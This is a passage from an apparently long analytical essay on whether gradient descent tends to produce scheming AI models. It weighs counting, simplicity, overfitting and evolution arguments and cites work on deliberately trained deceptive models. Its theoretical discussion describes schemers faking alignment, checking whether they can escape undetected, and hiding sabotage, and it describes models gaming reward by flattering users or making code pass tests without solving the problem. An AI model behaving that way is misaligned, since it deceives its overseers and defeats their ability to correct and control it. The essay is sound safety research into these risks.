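2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, provided that scheming really would serve that goal.
3. So more of the models that earn high reward are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

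The argument counts individual models that differ in their goals. Carlsmith uses "count" loosely, because there may be infinitely many possible goals, and comparing infinite sets requires a measure, a rule that assigns each set a size.

The prior enters at the fourth step. Let N₁ be the number of schemers that earn high reward and w₁ the average probability that SGD selects any particular one of them. Let N₂ and w₂ be the same quantities for the other models. Then

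P(schemer) = N₁w₁ / (N₁w₁ + N₂w₂).

The first three steps concern only N₁ and N₂. The conclusion also requires w₁ and w₂ to be roughly equal, or at least not different enough to offset the difference between N₁ and N₂. Carlsmith doubts that we can assume this, since schemers differ from other models in ways that may affect which models SGD selects.

He illustrates the problem with an invented ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals to every non-schemer goal. A random choice among them would almost always produce a schemer. But if each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals, 100 steps of selection would cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. Selection could therefore overcome a huge ratio easily, but only if it favours non-schemers, which the example doesn't show. If both kinds of model earn exactly the same reward, selecting for reward won't separate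 them, however many steps there are.

Carlsmith also compares the problem to guessing where Bob ate dinner. Suppose Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if each cuisine is. Neither figure is a good guide if Bob prefers Mexican food.

For this reason, Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. This argument still counts goals, but only to support treating scheming as a serious possibility. Carlsmith wouldn't give similar weight to the possibility that a model plays along in training because it wants its developers to get pay raises, since so few goals lead to it.

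The hazy argument doesn't imply any particular probability of scheming. Spreading probability evenly over the four kinds of model would give schemers 25%, while spreading it evenly over goals could give them nearly 100%. Carlsmith's estimate is also about 25%, but it doesn't come from this calculation. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

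### Two ways simplicity could favour schemers

The simplicity argument gives more weight to simpler goals. More goals can motivate scheming than fit any other kind of model, so the simplest schemer may have a simpler goal than the simplest model of any other kind. If SGD favours simplicity, and the models are otherwise equally complex, it should be more likely to produce the schemer.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways SGD might favour simplicity. In his "contributors to reward" frame, a simple goal takes up fewer parameters, and the model can use the ones it saves to earn more reward. In his "extra criteria" frame, SGD prefers the simpler model even when both earn the same reward. Only the second is an inductive bias as defined earlier. Carlsmith finds the first more convincing, though he accepts that there may be evidence for the second, including the finding by Mingard and colleagues that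 random parameters tend to produce simple functions.

The argument also needs a measure of simplicity. One is the length of a computer program that runs the same algorithm as the network, though this length depends on the programming language. Another is the number of parameters the network uses to run the algorithm. Carlsmith warns against a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". In that sense it is trivially true that SGD tends to select simple models, and calling schemers simple only restates the counting argument.

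Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives a version based on program length. He treats a model as a world model, a search procedure and an objective. Any model that performs well needs much the same world model and search procedure, so only the objectives differ in length. One kind of aligned model has the whole training objective written into its weights. Another has a pointer to it, such as an instruction to do whatever certain people want. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal. As developers train on more complex objectives, both kinds of aligned model get longer but the schemer doesn't, so Hubinger expects simplicity to favor the schemer eventually.

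He makes a separate argument for the case where the result depends heavily on the path training takes. Early in training, a model might acquire a proxy goal, such as collecting gold coins. Once the model understands how training works, gradient descent could improve its performance by making that goal long-term, because the model would then have its own reason to do whatever training rewards. Objections to counting goals don't refute this argument, because it depends on which changes improve performance fastest.

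### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

Carlsmith estimates how much of a trillion-parameter model's capacity a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If the model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

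Even this estimate is probably too high, because a schemer also has to understand what its developers want. If a model already has that concept in its world model, making it the goal may only require a pointer to it. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, so a 50-bit code is enough to give each one its own label. If each bit takes one parameter, and the simplest non-schemer goal has a pointer of roughly average length, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

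Whether 50 parameters is a small advantage depends on why SGD favours simplicity. A model is unlikely to earn noticeably more reward by having 50 extra parameters out of a trillion. But suppose SGD favours simplicity independently of reward, and each extra bit in a goal's description halves the probability of that goal. Then a goal that takes 50 more bits is 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times less likely. Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but someone who does can't dismiss the advantage just because the model has a trillion parameters.

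Hubinger measures the problem in bits for this reason. He thinks developers might overcome a 10-bit advantage for deception with a fairly modest change to training, but a 10,000-bit advantage might require a fundamentally different training process. He is unsure how large the advantage is. Carlsmith's toy calculation would put it much closer to 10 bits than to 10,000.

A very strong preference for simple goals also implies that if "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, SGD should produce hydrogen maximizers even if training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible, and most stories about scheming involve goals more closely connected to training. One could reply that training makes frequently used concepts simpler to turn into goals, but that would also help the intended goal and the goal of earning reward, since training involves both constantly.

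Strong selection for simplicity could also remove the motive for scheming. A model schemes partly to protect its current goal from further training. Good behavior doesn't protect that goal if SGD will keep replacing it with simpler ones however well the model behaves.

### The cost of extra reasoning

Carlsmith lists three kinds of reasoning that schemers have to do and other models don't. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to check whether it could now escape or take power, without falling for tests designed to catch it. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to plan and hide the sabotage.

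Carlsmith compares the extra computation a schemer uses for reasoning with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. Suppose a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to do well in training takes ten of them. The decision then uses 0.1% of the computation that could have gone directly towards earning reward, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore thinks the extra computation probably matters more than the saved parameters. He calls the comparison very rough, since a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work or remember its conclusion from earlier. The comparison also treats 1% of computation and 1% of parameters as equally valuable, which may be wrong.

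Both differences might be too small to matter. If a 0.1% difference in computation doesn't affect which model training produces, the outcome may depend on other things, such as when the developers stop training.

Hubinger agrees that speed counts against deception, but expects SGD's preference for speed to be weak. He points to networks of different sizes trained to translate text. The smallest ones that could fit the training data perfectly performed worst on new data, and he concludes that selecting for speed makes networks generalize badly. But a smaller network does less computation and also has fewer parameters. If we measure simplicity by the number of parameters, the same result could count against a preference for simplicity.

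The extra reasoning may also take parameters. If a schemer needed even 51 additional parameters to decide when to defect, they would cancel the whole saving from the shorter pointer. Hubinger answers that every capable model already has a general search procedure, which a schemer can apply to the question of how to behave in training. The model then reaches its conclusions while running, so they don't need to be stored in its weights. Whether a schemer needs extra parameters therefore depends on how general that procedure is. If a network's planning ability consists largely of habits suited to its training tasks, planning a deception could require machinery that non-scheming models lack.

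### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the strict argument's reasoning to a question with a known answer. A network that generalizes has to give the right outputs on new inputs, but one that memorizes its training data can give any outputs on them, so there are many more ways to memorize than to generalize. By the strict argument's reasoning, we should therefore expect SGD to produce networks that memorize, but in practice it usually produces networks that generalize.

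Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

ways to assign an answer to every pair. Training on 992 problems fixes 992 of the answers and leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit. Belrose and Pope couldn't compute the share of these with more than 50% accuracy on new problems, because it was too small for their software. A rough binomial estimate puts it at about one in 10^185,000,000. Yet the network they describe did generalize.

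They also note that wider networks can express more functions, so by the same reasoning wider networks should generalize worse, but they usually generalize better. An inability to represent bad solutions can't explain this, because researchers have deliberately trained poisoned networks.

This shows that SGD doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit the training data. We could instead count parameter settings, weighted by how likely random initialization is to produce them. That count doesn't always predict overfitting, since the functions Mingard and colleagues found by approximate random sampling made about as few errors as those found by SGD.

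So the objection applies directly to an argument that gives functions equal weight. The strict argument instead gives equal weight to models with different goals, but it still needs a reason why equal weighting should work for goals when it fails so badly for functions. Finding more schemers doesn't provide one. Carlsmith had already declined to rely on the strict argument for much the same reason.

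### Indifference and separable goals

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. They cite van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. The probability that a cube has sides of at most 1 metre is one half if every length is equally likely, but one eighth if every volume up to 8 cubic metres is equally likely.

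The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes avoiding such conflicts by applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If a cube's side length explains its volume, we should be indifferent over lengths. Belrose and Pope don't accept this view, but they argue that people who worry about scheming need something like it. If a model has a "goal slot" whose contents determine what it does, we could be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over behaviours. The comparison with overfitting would then not refute the counting argument.

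They reject this picture of goals, which they call goal realism. They think an AI learns many habits that apply in different situations, and people describe it as having a goal when that summarizes its behaviour well. They also expect separate goal slots to be rare, because a network that can pursue any goal has to keep information and abilities that its actual task doesn't require.

Even an explicit internal objective might not determine behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier selects the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considers a huge number of plans, they expect it to choose one that exploits flaws in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room. They don't expect it to blackmail the administrators into cancelling surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training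 data would have led it to score such a plan highly.

These points weaken any calculation that treats the goal as a separate part of the model, including Hubinger's sum of three lengths and Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer, but they don't refute every account of goals. Carlsmith replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that people do represent goals explicitly. Wanting to go to New York, for example, can help explain why someone buys a plane ticket. If advanced models plan this way, describing them as having goals would be more than a convenient summary. Another commenter pointed out that evolution optimized whole organisms and still produced very modular ones, so training a network as a whole doesn't rule out separate parts.

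Giving up goal realism also doesn't settle how a model will behave in new situations. Belrose and Pope argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is reassuring if deployment resembles training. But Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents kept running to the right after the coin was moved, which was a failure whether or not they had anything like a goal slot.

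Carlsmith also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give each resident a probability of around one in a thousand. A reply in defense of the essay was that people are a natural unit there because a detective cares about individual people, but there is no similarly natural way to divide up goals. That seems right as an objection to any precise number, but it doesn't tell us what probability to give scheming when we know little about SGD.

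### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied in the same comments that counting arguments are valid if they count programs properly. If a program is written by tossing a coin for each bit, forever, the chance of getting a particular program that needs n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, because the first n tosses have to match it and the rest can be anything. Short programs therefore get much more weight than long ones.

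This count predicts that networks should generalize. In the addition example, a program that stores the 992 training answers as a list needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone, since each takes about 14.3. Suppose a program that adds needs 500 bits. The memorizing program can give any answers to the other 99,999,008 problems, but this freedom gives it no advantage, because the adding program's bits after the 500th can also take any value. The count therefore favours adding by a factor of about 2¹³⁵⁰⁰.

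Hubinger then applies the same count to scheming. He assumes that all the models share a world model and a search procedure. Let a be the number of bits needed to specify an aligned objective, l the number needed to make an objective long-term, and b the number needed to complete any particular long-term objective. He assumes that

l < a < l + b.

For example, let l = 10, a = 20 and b = 15. The aligned objective takes 20 bits and each deceptive one takes 25, so each deceptive objective is 1/32 as likely as the aligned one. But a schemer can have any long-term objective, so only the first 10 bits have to be right. Deceptive objectives together therefore have probability 2⁻¹⁰, 1,024 times that of the aligned one.

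This combines a count with a simplicity weighting, and it shows that the simplest member of a class can be a poor guide to the rest. Hubinger had said in his talk that comparing the simplest members is usually a good enough approximation. Here that comparison would favour the aligned model.

The result depends on the assumption that almost every completion of the first 10 bits gives a goal that makes a capable model scheme. If only one completion in 2¹⁵ did, deceptive objectives would have a total probability of 2⁻²⁵ and the aligned objective would be more likely. Another commenter objected that Hubinger's calculation includes only one objective that earns high reward without deception. A model might instead pursue something highly correlated with reward, which wouldn't be exactly what its developers wanted but wouldn't make it a schemer. Hubinger agreed that this complicates the calculation,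 but defended his version as the simplest one that shows counting can be consistent with generalization.

One of the essay's authors saw no reason to expect this reasoning to apply to neural networks, since the coin-tossing prior comes from the theory of Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory. The author also objected to calling the prior indifference, because it gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs.

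Hubinger said he would be happy to count over a network's actual parameters, but that we don't understand them well enough to do so. Researchers have estimated how common particular functions are in small networks, but nobody has done this for goals, and it isn't clear how anyone would recognize a goal from the parameters of a randomly sampled network. In the talk, Hubinger had said there was essentially only one way to be internally aligned. That can't be a count of parameter settings, because many different settings would compute the same function.

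### Uncertainty about SGD, or a theory of it

Carlsmith's main reply is to separate two kinds of argument. One, the hazy counting argument, is that we should be worried about scheming because many goals lead to it and we are uncertain about SGD's biases. The other, which includes the simplicity argument, is that SGD has a particular bias that favours schemers.

He accepts that the first kind of reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had tested it, but he doesn't think this would have been unreasonable. Suppose Bob's city has many more cinemas than golf courses, and we learn that Bob played golf last week. We would have been wrong to expect him to see a film, but we would learn little from that mistake about where he eats.

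That comparison may be too favourable to the hazy argument. Bob's tastes in leisure and food can be unrelated, whereas the same training process and parameter–function map determine both whether a network memorizes and what it does in new situations. Evidence that large counts don't predict memorization should make us trust them less as predictors of behaviour in new situations. How much less depends on why networks avoid overfitting, which Carlsmith thinks the discussion should focus on. If SGD avoids memorizing because it is biased towards models of type X, we need to know what X is and whether schemers are of that type.

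If the prior favors simplicity, the evidence against overfitting could even support the simplicity argument. Hubinger takes this view. He regards deception as a simple strategy that makes a model do well across many training situations, and says he would worry less about it if networks tended to memorize. Ordinary generalization doesn't rule out scheming, because a schemer would be just as capable on new inputs as any other model.

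Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument by saying that SGD should prefer networks that overfit, because such a network can output a constant on everything outside the training set, which is very simple. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant doesn't seem simple at all. The addition example supports him because the program would still have to store the training answers, and the parody works only if one ignores that.

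| Argument | What it counts or weighs | How it assigns weight | Does the overfitting objection defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict counting | Models with different goals | Equally | Yes, unless something makes equal weighting right for goals |
| Hazy counting | Models with different goals | Leaves the weights open | No, but it makes the count less informative |
| Simplicity that earns reward | Parameters used by the goal | By the effect on reward | No |
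| Simplicity apart from reward | Program length or parameters used | More to simpler models | No, since such a preference could explain generalization |
| Hubinger's count | Programs | Halved for each bit that must be right | No, for the same reason |

### Do known biases count against scheming?

Belrose and Pope argue that SGD's known biases make scheming unlikely, and they put its probability at perhaps 0.1% or less. Networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to behave well for a long time and then act very differently in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They also describe deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement.

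The low-frequency preference is the better supported of the two, because random ReLU networks clearly show it. But it depends on the architecture, and it doesn't stop networks from learning sharp changes when training requires them. A network that does addition, for example, has to change all four digits of its answer when 4,999 + 0 becomes 4,999 + 1. Training rewards only a schemer's good behaviour, so it gives the schemer no comparable reason to learn the switch. This supports Belrose and Pope if we treat the switch as a separate rule that the network has to learn.

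If the model has a general planning ability, it needn't have a separate rule for switching from good behaviour to a takeover attempt. The same plan of seeking power when possible would produce both, depending on the situation, just as one rule for addition gives very different sums. It is also unclear how to measure frequency here. Two prompts that differ by a few words may be close together as inputs but far apart in the network's internal representation if only one of them implies that nobody is watching. The experiments on random networks mostly used simple numerical inputs, so they can't show which distance matters.

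Experiments with trained deception don't settle the question either, because they test whether SGD keeps a deceptive strategy that already exists, while a prior over goals concerns whether SGD produces one in the first place. Hubinger cited work in which he and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave deceptively in certain conditions. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He took this as strong evidence that training won't naturally eliminate such reasoning just because it requires extra computation. A commenter objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly, so the result may not apply to deception that a model adopts as a means to its own goals. Hubinger acknowledged that the models hadn't become deceptive naturally and that his word "disprove" may have been too strong.

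### Predicting motives from selection

A more recent approach starts from what training selects for. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* examines which patterns of thinking would cause themselves to have influence after training. Besides schemers, it describes fitness-seekers and kludges. Fitness-seekers want selection itself, or something close to it, such as reward. Kludges combine motives that happen to work well on the training tasks, such as flattering users and writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

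The best-performing versions of all three would behave the same way during training, including exploiting a flaw in the reward if doing so earned more reward. They could act very differently afterwards, because a schemer might try to disable oversight while a kludge might have no plan for situations unlike those in training. According to the post, its model also leaves out important influences, including how an AI's motives may change as it reflects on them or communicates with other AIs.

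This approach replaces the vague set of all possible goals with a more definite question about which motives would get a model selected. But when several motives lead to equally successful behaviour, selection doesn't favour any of them, so we need a prior again. We could count schemers' possible goals, count the combinations of small motives that make up a kludge, or weigh each by how simple it is or how much extra reasoning it requires. Counting combinations might well favour kludges, since there are so many of them. The strict counting argument has no rule for whether each combination should count as one model or as many.

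## What would an optimizer-specific finding change in those arguments?

Experiments on inductive bias could help fill in the weights that the scheming arguments assume or leave open. Suppose that on some task an intended goal and a proxy earn the same reward in training. Researchers run a matched comparison of SGD, evolutionary search and random sampling on one network, and count how often each group pursues the proxy in new conditions. We can write the odds that SGD produces the proxy instead of the intended goal as

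odds under SGD = volume odds × optimizer factor.

The volume odds are the odds among randomly sampled networks that fit the training data. The optimizer factor is the number we multiply them by to get the odds under SGD, so it measures how much SGD itself changes the odds but not why. Evolutionary search has its own factor, defined the same way.

The table shows this for four possible results. Its figures are for an illustrative case in which 80% of networks pursue the proxy where the failure "appears" and 10% do where it doesn't.

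| Where the failure appears | Volume odds | SGD's factor | Evolution's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and random sampling | 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/36 |
| SGD only | 1 to 9 | 36 | 1 |
| Evolution only | 1 to 9 | 1 | 36 |
| None of them | 1 to 9 | 1 | 1 |

Without the random networks, the first two rows would look the same, with 80% for SGD and 10% for evolution.

### Four possible results

If the failure appears under both SGD and random sampling, SGD is returning what is already common in the parameter space. This supports using parameter volume as a prior for SGD, but it gives less support to the strict counting argument. If training leaves one intended goal and nine proxies possible, weighting all ten equally predicts a failure rate of 90%, which is close to 80%. But if nearly all the failures involve the same proxy, equal weighting overestimates how often the other eight appear. A simplicity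 argument would gain support if that proxy were the simplest goal by a measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

If only SGD-trained networks fail, parameter volume alone is a poor guide to what SGD produces. This would weaken both the argument that schemers are likely because they are common in parameter space and the argument that they are unlikely because they are rare. The result would not refute the hazy counting argument, which leaves SGD's biases open, but it would show how thoroughly those biases can override a count.

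An SGD-only result supports a simplicity argument only if the proxy is simpler in the sense the argument uses. Hubinger's version requires the proxy to have a shorter description as a goal. Finding that the proxy's feature has larger values, or that pursuing it produces a lower-frequency function, wouldn't support that version. The result also doesn't support the version in which a simple goal saves parameters and so earns more reward, because both goals earned the same reward in the test.

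Real training may not produce such ties. Carlsmith compares predicting which model SGD will produce to predicting which house someone will buy when they search hard for the lowest price but also have other criteria that we understand poorly. Carlsmith would base his prediction mainly on price. The test above compares only models that earn the same reward. If schemers and other models earn even slightly different rewards, that difference could outweigh an optimizer's bias that looked decisive in the test.

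If only evolved networks learn the proxy, neither parameter volume nor SGD favours it on this task. That would be evidence against the strict counting argument if there were many possible proxies, and against the simplicity argument if the proxy was the simpler goal. The strict counting argument wrongly predicts overfitting for the same reason. The result would matter more to developers who tune models with evolution strategies and to anyone who draws conclusions about AI from biological evolution.

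If none of the methods produces the failure, equal weighting of goals again predicts poorly, but only if the failure was possible. Researchers would have to show that the network can represent the proxy, for instance by deliberately training a network to pursue it, and that the training data don't rule the proxy out. The result would weaken the hazy argument only slightly, since small networks that can't plan ahead couldn't scheme anyway.

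### Odds for a schemer

The same formula applies to scheming. Suppose that among randomly sampled networks that earn high reward, there is one schemer for every ten other models, and that SGD's factor in favour of schemers is 3. The odds of a schemer are then

1/10 × 3 = 3/10,

or 3 to 10, which raises the probability from 9% to 23%. With a factor of one third, the probability would fall to 3%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either one for schemers. Doing so would require counting schemers among both random and SGD-trained networks.

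Researchers can't assume that SGD favours different failures by the same factor. It might favour a colour shortcut by a factor of 36 but neither favour nor disfavour scheming. The factor can also change during training. Carlsmith mentions epoch-wise double descent, in which a network reaches zero training error while still making many errors on new data, then makes fewer as training continues. One explanation is that the extra training gives SGD's inductive biases more time to affect the network.

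### A simple function and a simple goal

Most of the experiments on inductive bias measure the simplicity of functions, while the scheming arguments concern the simplicity of goals. Even for functions, a short description doesn't guarantee simple behaviour. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, gives the example of the 3n + 1 algorithm, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this until the result is 1 takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27 and 18 from 28. A few lines of code can compute the number of steps, but the function is complex when measured by frequency, because its output changes sharply between neighbouring inputs. Evidence that SGD is biased towards low-frequency functions therefore doesn't show that it is biased towards short programs.

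Goals are a further step away. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but the function from positions to good moves is very complicated.

A commenter on Vendrov's post points out that if training favours short descriptions, it favours a short description of the whole model, not only of its goal. The commenter adds that an arbitrary goal with a short description could be more complicated than the intended one in other ways. For example, it would probably concern the world beyond the training episode, which could give the model a reason to scheme. So even if training demonstrably favours short programs, it may not favour goals that people find simple.

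### Does SGD favour internal search?

A simple goal matters most if the network contains something that can search for ways to achieve it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper that Vendrov quotes, argues that training will tend to produce such a search. Writing out good behaviour case by case takes a very long program, but a search procedure with a simple objective can work out what to do as it runs. Vendrov agrees that search makes programs shorter, but he doubts that SGD selects for short programs strongly enough to make up for the computation a search requires.

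Vendrov defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which for ten different items takes 10! = 3,628,800 shuffles on average. A network can't work like this because its architecture limits the computation it does on each input. In Vendrov's illustration, it has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answer within these limits. Computation used for search isn't available for a better direct policy, so a large collection of rules of thumb may do better than search.

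Vendrov thinks evolution is different because whatever it passes on has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections separately, so evolution has to favour compact descriptions. This would be an optimizer-specific effect, but many evolutionary searches on networks wouldn't show it. Evolution strategies vary every weight separately, so they have no such bottleneck. HyperNEAT's compact encoding does create one, so it would test Vendrov's claim better.

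He also allows that SGD might select for search on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes. It might also produce goal-directed systems that don't search, much as a thermostat regulates temperature without comparing alternatives. If he is right, networks could still have unintended goals, but arguments that treat the goal as a short input to a general search procedure would be weaker.

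Much of the disagreement in the replies is about what "search" means. One commenter uses it for any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. People rarely plan by comparing many complete plans; they work on subproblems and use abstractions and analogies, which Vendrov wouldn't call very search-like. The broader meaning seems more relevant to scheming, because a model that can plan for whatever goal it has could scheme without comparing thousands of options. Wentworth also gave two reasons to expect search. General-purpose heuristics can reduce the computation it takes, and problems break down into smaller problems, so one procedure that accepts any goal is useful many times.

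In another exchange, a commenter argued that behaviours with short descriptions fill more of the parameter space, so SGD tends to find them because it starts from a random point. Vendrov replied with the example of a model consisting of a single square matrix. A non-invertible matrix, which maps different inputs to the same output, can behave more simply, and each such behaviour may fill more volume than any one invertible behaviour. Yet a random matrix is almost certain to be invertible, so starting from random parameters hardly favours the simpler kind. He thinks SGD generalizes because it finds functions with a small norm, a measure of size, rather than functions with short descriptions. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If volume is responsible, random networks that fit the data should use search about as often as SGD-trained ones do.

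Nobody in the exchange had an experiment that could settle this. *Searching for Search*, a later post, says we have very little idea what kinds of algorithm networks learn. Vendrov's fixed computation budget applies less well to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because each word they write gives them another round of computation.

### When the path of training matters

The optimizer factor is most useful if it varies little from run to run. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes training as having high path dependence if runs with the same setup can produce very different models, depending on what each one learned along the way, and low path dependence if similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on.

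Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data, and some copies generalized very differently from others. In reinforcement learning, one run can succeed while another with identical settings learns almost nothing. As evidence of low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which some networks trained on arithmetic generalize badly for a long time and then settle on an exact algorithm. He also cites the close match between SGD and random sampling in Mingard and colleagues' work. He leans slightly toward low path dependence, and says real training may fall somewhere in between.

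If path dependence is low, a factor that researchers measure in one set of runs should hold in similar runs. If path dependence is high, the factor is an average over many training paths, and changing the order of the data could alter it. The preferences of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents varied with the random seed, which suggests that small reinforcement learning agents can be quite path-dependent.

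Hubinger's argument for deception under high path dependence relies on SGD taking the steepest route to better performance. To give a model exactly the intended goal, SGD would have to perfect the model's proxies before the model understood its own training. Each refinement of a proxy brings a smaller gain than the last, so SGD will probably improve the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. Giving the model a pointer to what its developers want can also take many corrections, because the pointer may pick out the wrong thing. Hubinger expects SGD to make the model pursue an existing proxy over the long term instead, because that is a smaller change.

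A mutation search doesn't follow the steepest improvement, so it might keep whichever of these changes came up first. The methods could also differ after the model has begun to scheme. All long-term goals that lead a model to play along with training then earn the same reward, so Hubinger expects SGD to leave the model's early proxy in place, apart from the effects of regularization. A lineage of mutants would keep drifting among the equally successful goals. The two methods could therefore start with the same proxy and end with different goals, even if neither is biased toward simpler ones.

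A misgeneralization test also covers only the first stage of the process Hubinger describes. Hubinger assumes training varied enough that the model has to understand exactly what its developers want, so the coin would no longer always be on the right. A test that keeps the coin on the right throughout training shows which proxy a network learns first, but not whether further training would correct that proxy or turn it into a long-term goal.

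### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it through reinforcement learning, using human feedback or other rewards. Because reinforcement learning starts from these pretrained weights rather than random ones, the relevant volume odds are those among high-reward settings nearby. These odds can differ greatly from the odds across the whole parameter space.

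The unit with 27 settings shows how much the starting point matters. With the first training set, 80% of the settings that fit computed "always 0". Suppose earlier training has left the unit computing x₂, which also fits. If we count only this setting and those that differ from it by 1 in a single parameter, four settings fit and two of them, or 50%, compute "always 0". Because the unit already makes no errors, the perceptron rule wouldn't change it.

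Pretraining could make scheming more or less likely. Hubinger guesses that a model trained only to predict text won't be deceptive, because prediction is a simple goal that SGD can easily give the model. He thinks training on something like human approval could change this, because approval is harder to specify. By then the model knows a lot about machine learning from papers in its training data, so it may understand its training before it has acquired the intended goal. In his path argument, that order is dangerous. But pretraining also gives the model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which may make it easier for SGD to give it the intended goal.

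Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also assumes that developers will keep using pretraining, but his estimate is far lower than Carlsmith's 25%. He considers goal-directed behaviour one of the properties necessary for deception. A text predictor may have little of this when reinforcement learning begins, so the order in which a model acquires goals and knowledge matters to both arguments.

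The same limit applies to comparisons of evolution strategies with GRPO, because these also start from pretrained models. If the same unintended goal remains after training with either method, it may have come from pretraining. If it remains with only one, the difference shows how each method tends to change the pretrained model.

### Arguing from human evolution

Some writers reason in the opposite direction, from what evolution did to what SGD will do. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet people use contraception. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, this comparison is Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment methods based on gradient descent will fail.

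Even the premise is in dispute. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would presumably refuse, which suggests that genetic fitness isn't their ultimate goal. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. If intelligent species commonly stopped behaving in ways that promote fitness, it argues, we should find traces of earlier ones that died out. These claims are compatible, because people can spread their genes successfully without wanting to. But a developer who worries about what an AI will do once it has new options has reason to care about its motives as well as its past behavior.

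Pope, who wrote the overfitting objection with Belrose, rejects the inference from evolution to AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he stresses how many more updates happen through learning within a lifetime than through the selection of genomes. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Culture passes on some of what the brain learned, but most of it is lost at death, whereas SGD directly adjusts the network that will perform the task.

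Pope also denies that people's behaviour today is an example of misgeneralization. Modern brains learn in the modern environment, rather than being trained in the ancestral one and then moved, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs. One could answer that the genome stayed much the same while its environment changed, which makes this a case of misgeneralization at the level of the genome. But the closest parallel in AI would then be a fixed learning procedure that trains new networks on new data, not one trained network facing new inputs.

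A summary of the dispute under Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* includes a further objection, that evolution couldn't make our ancestors value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Language models do learn concepts of what people want. Pope says elsewhere that methods with access to a system's internals, such as gradient descent, control it better than methods that can only score its behaviour. This may be true in general, but when two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the gradient of that reward contains no information about which one the developers intended.

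Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about AI here. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers, he argues, have nothing to learn from this. Mowshowitz objects, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that this standard would rule out nearly all arguments from comparable cases, since we could dismiss any case whose mechanism we understood and didn't find in AI. Pope answers that superficially similar cases with entirely different causes shouldn't change our expectations.

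How much the arguments should change depends on how confident we are that the causes differ. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that SGD will produce unintended goals in some future system, and a 20% probability that evolution and SGD share a mechanism that gives them the same result. If they don't share one, assume evolution would produce unintended goals 80% of the time whatever SGD does. The human case then has a probability of 84% if SGD produces unintended goals and 64% if it doesn't, which raises our 50% to 57%. With no chance of a shared mechanism, it stays at 50%, as Pope says. These numbers are invented too, but they show that evolution can provide weak evidence.

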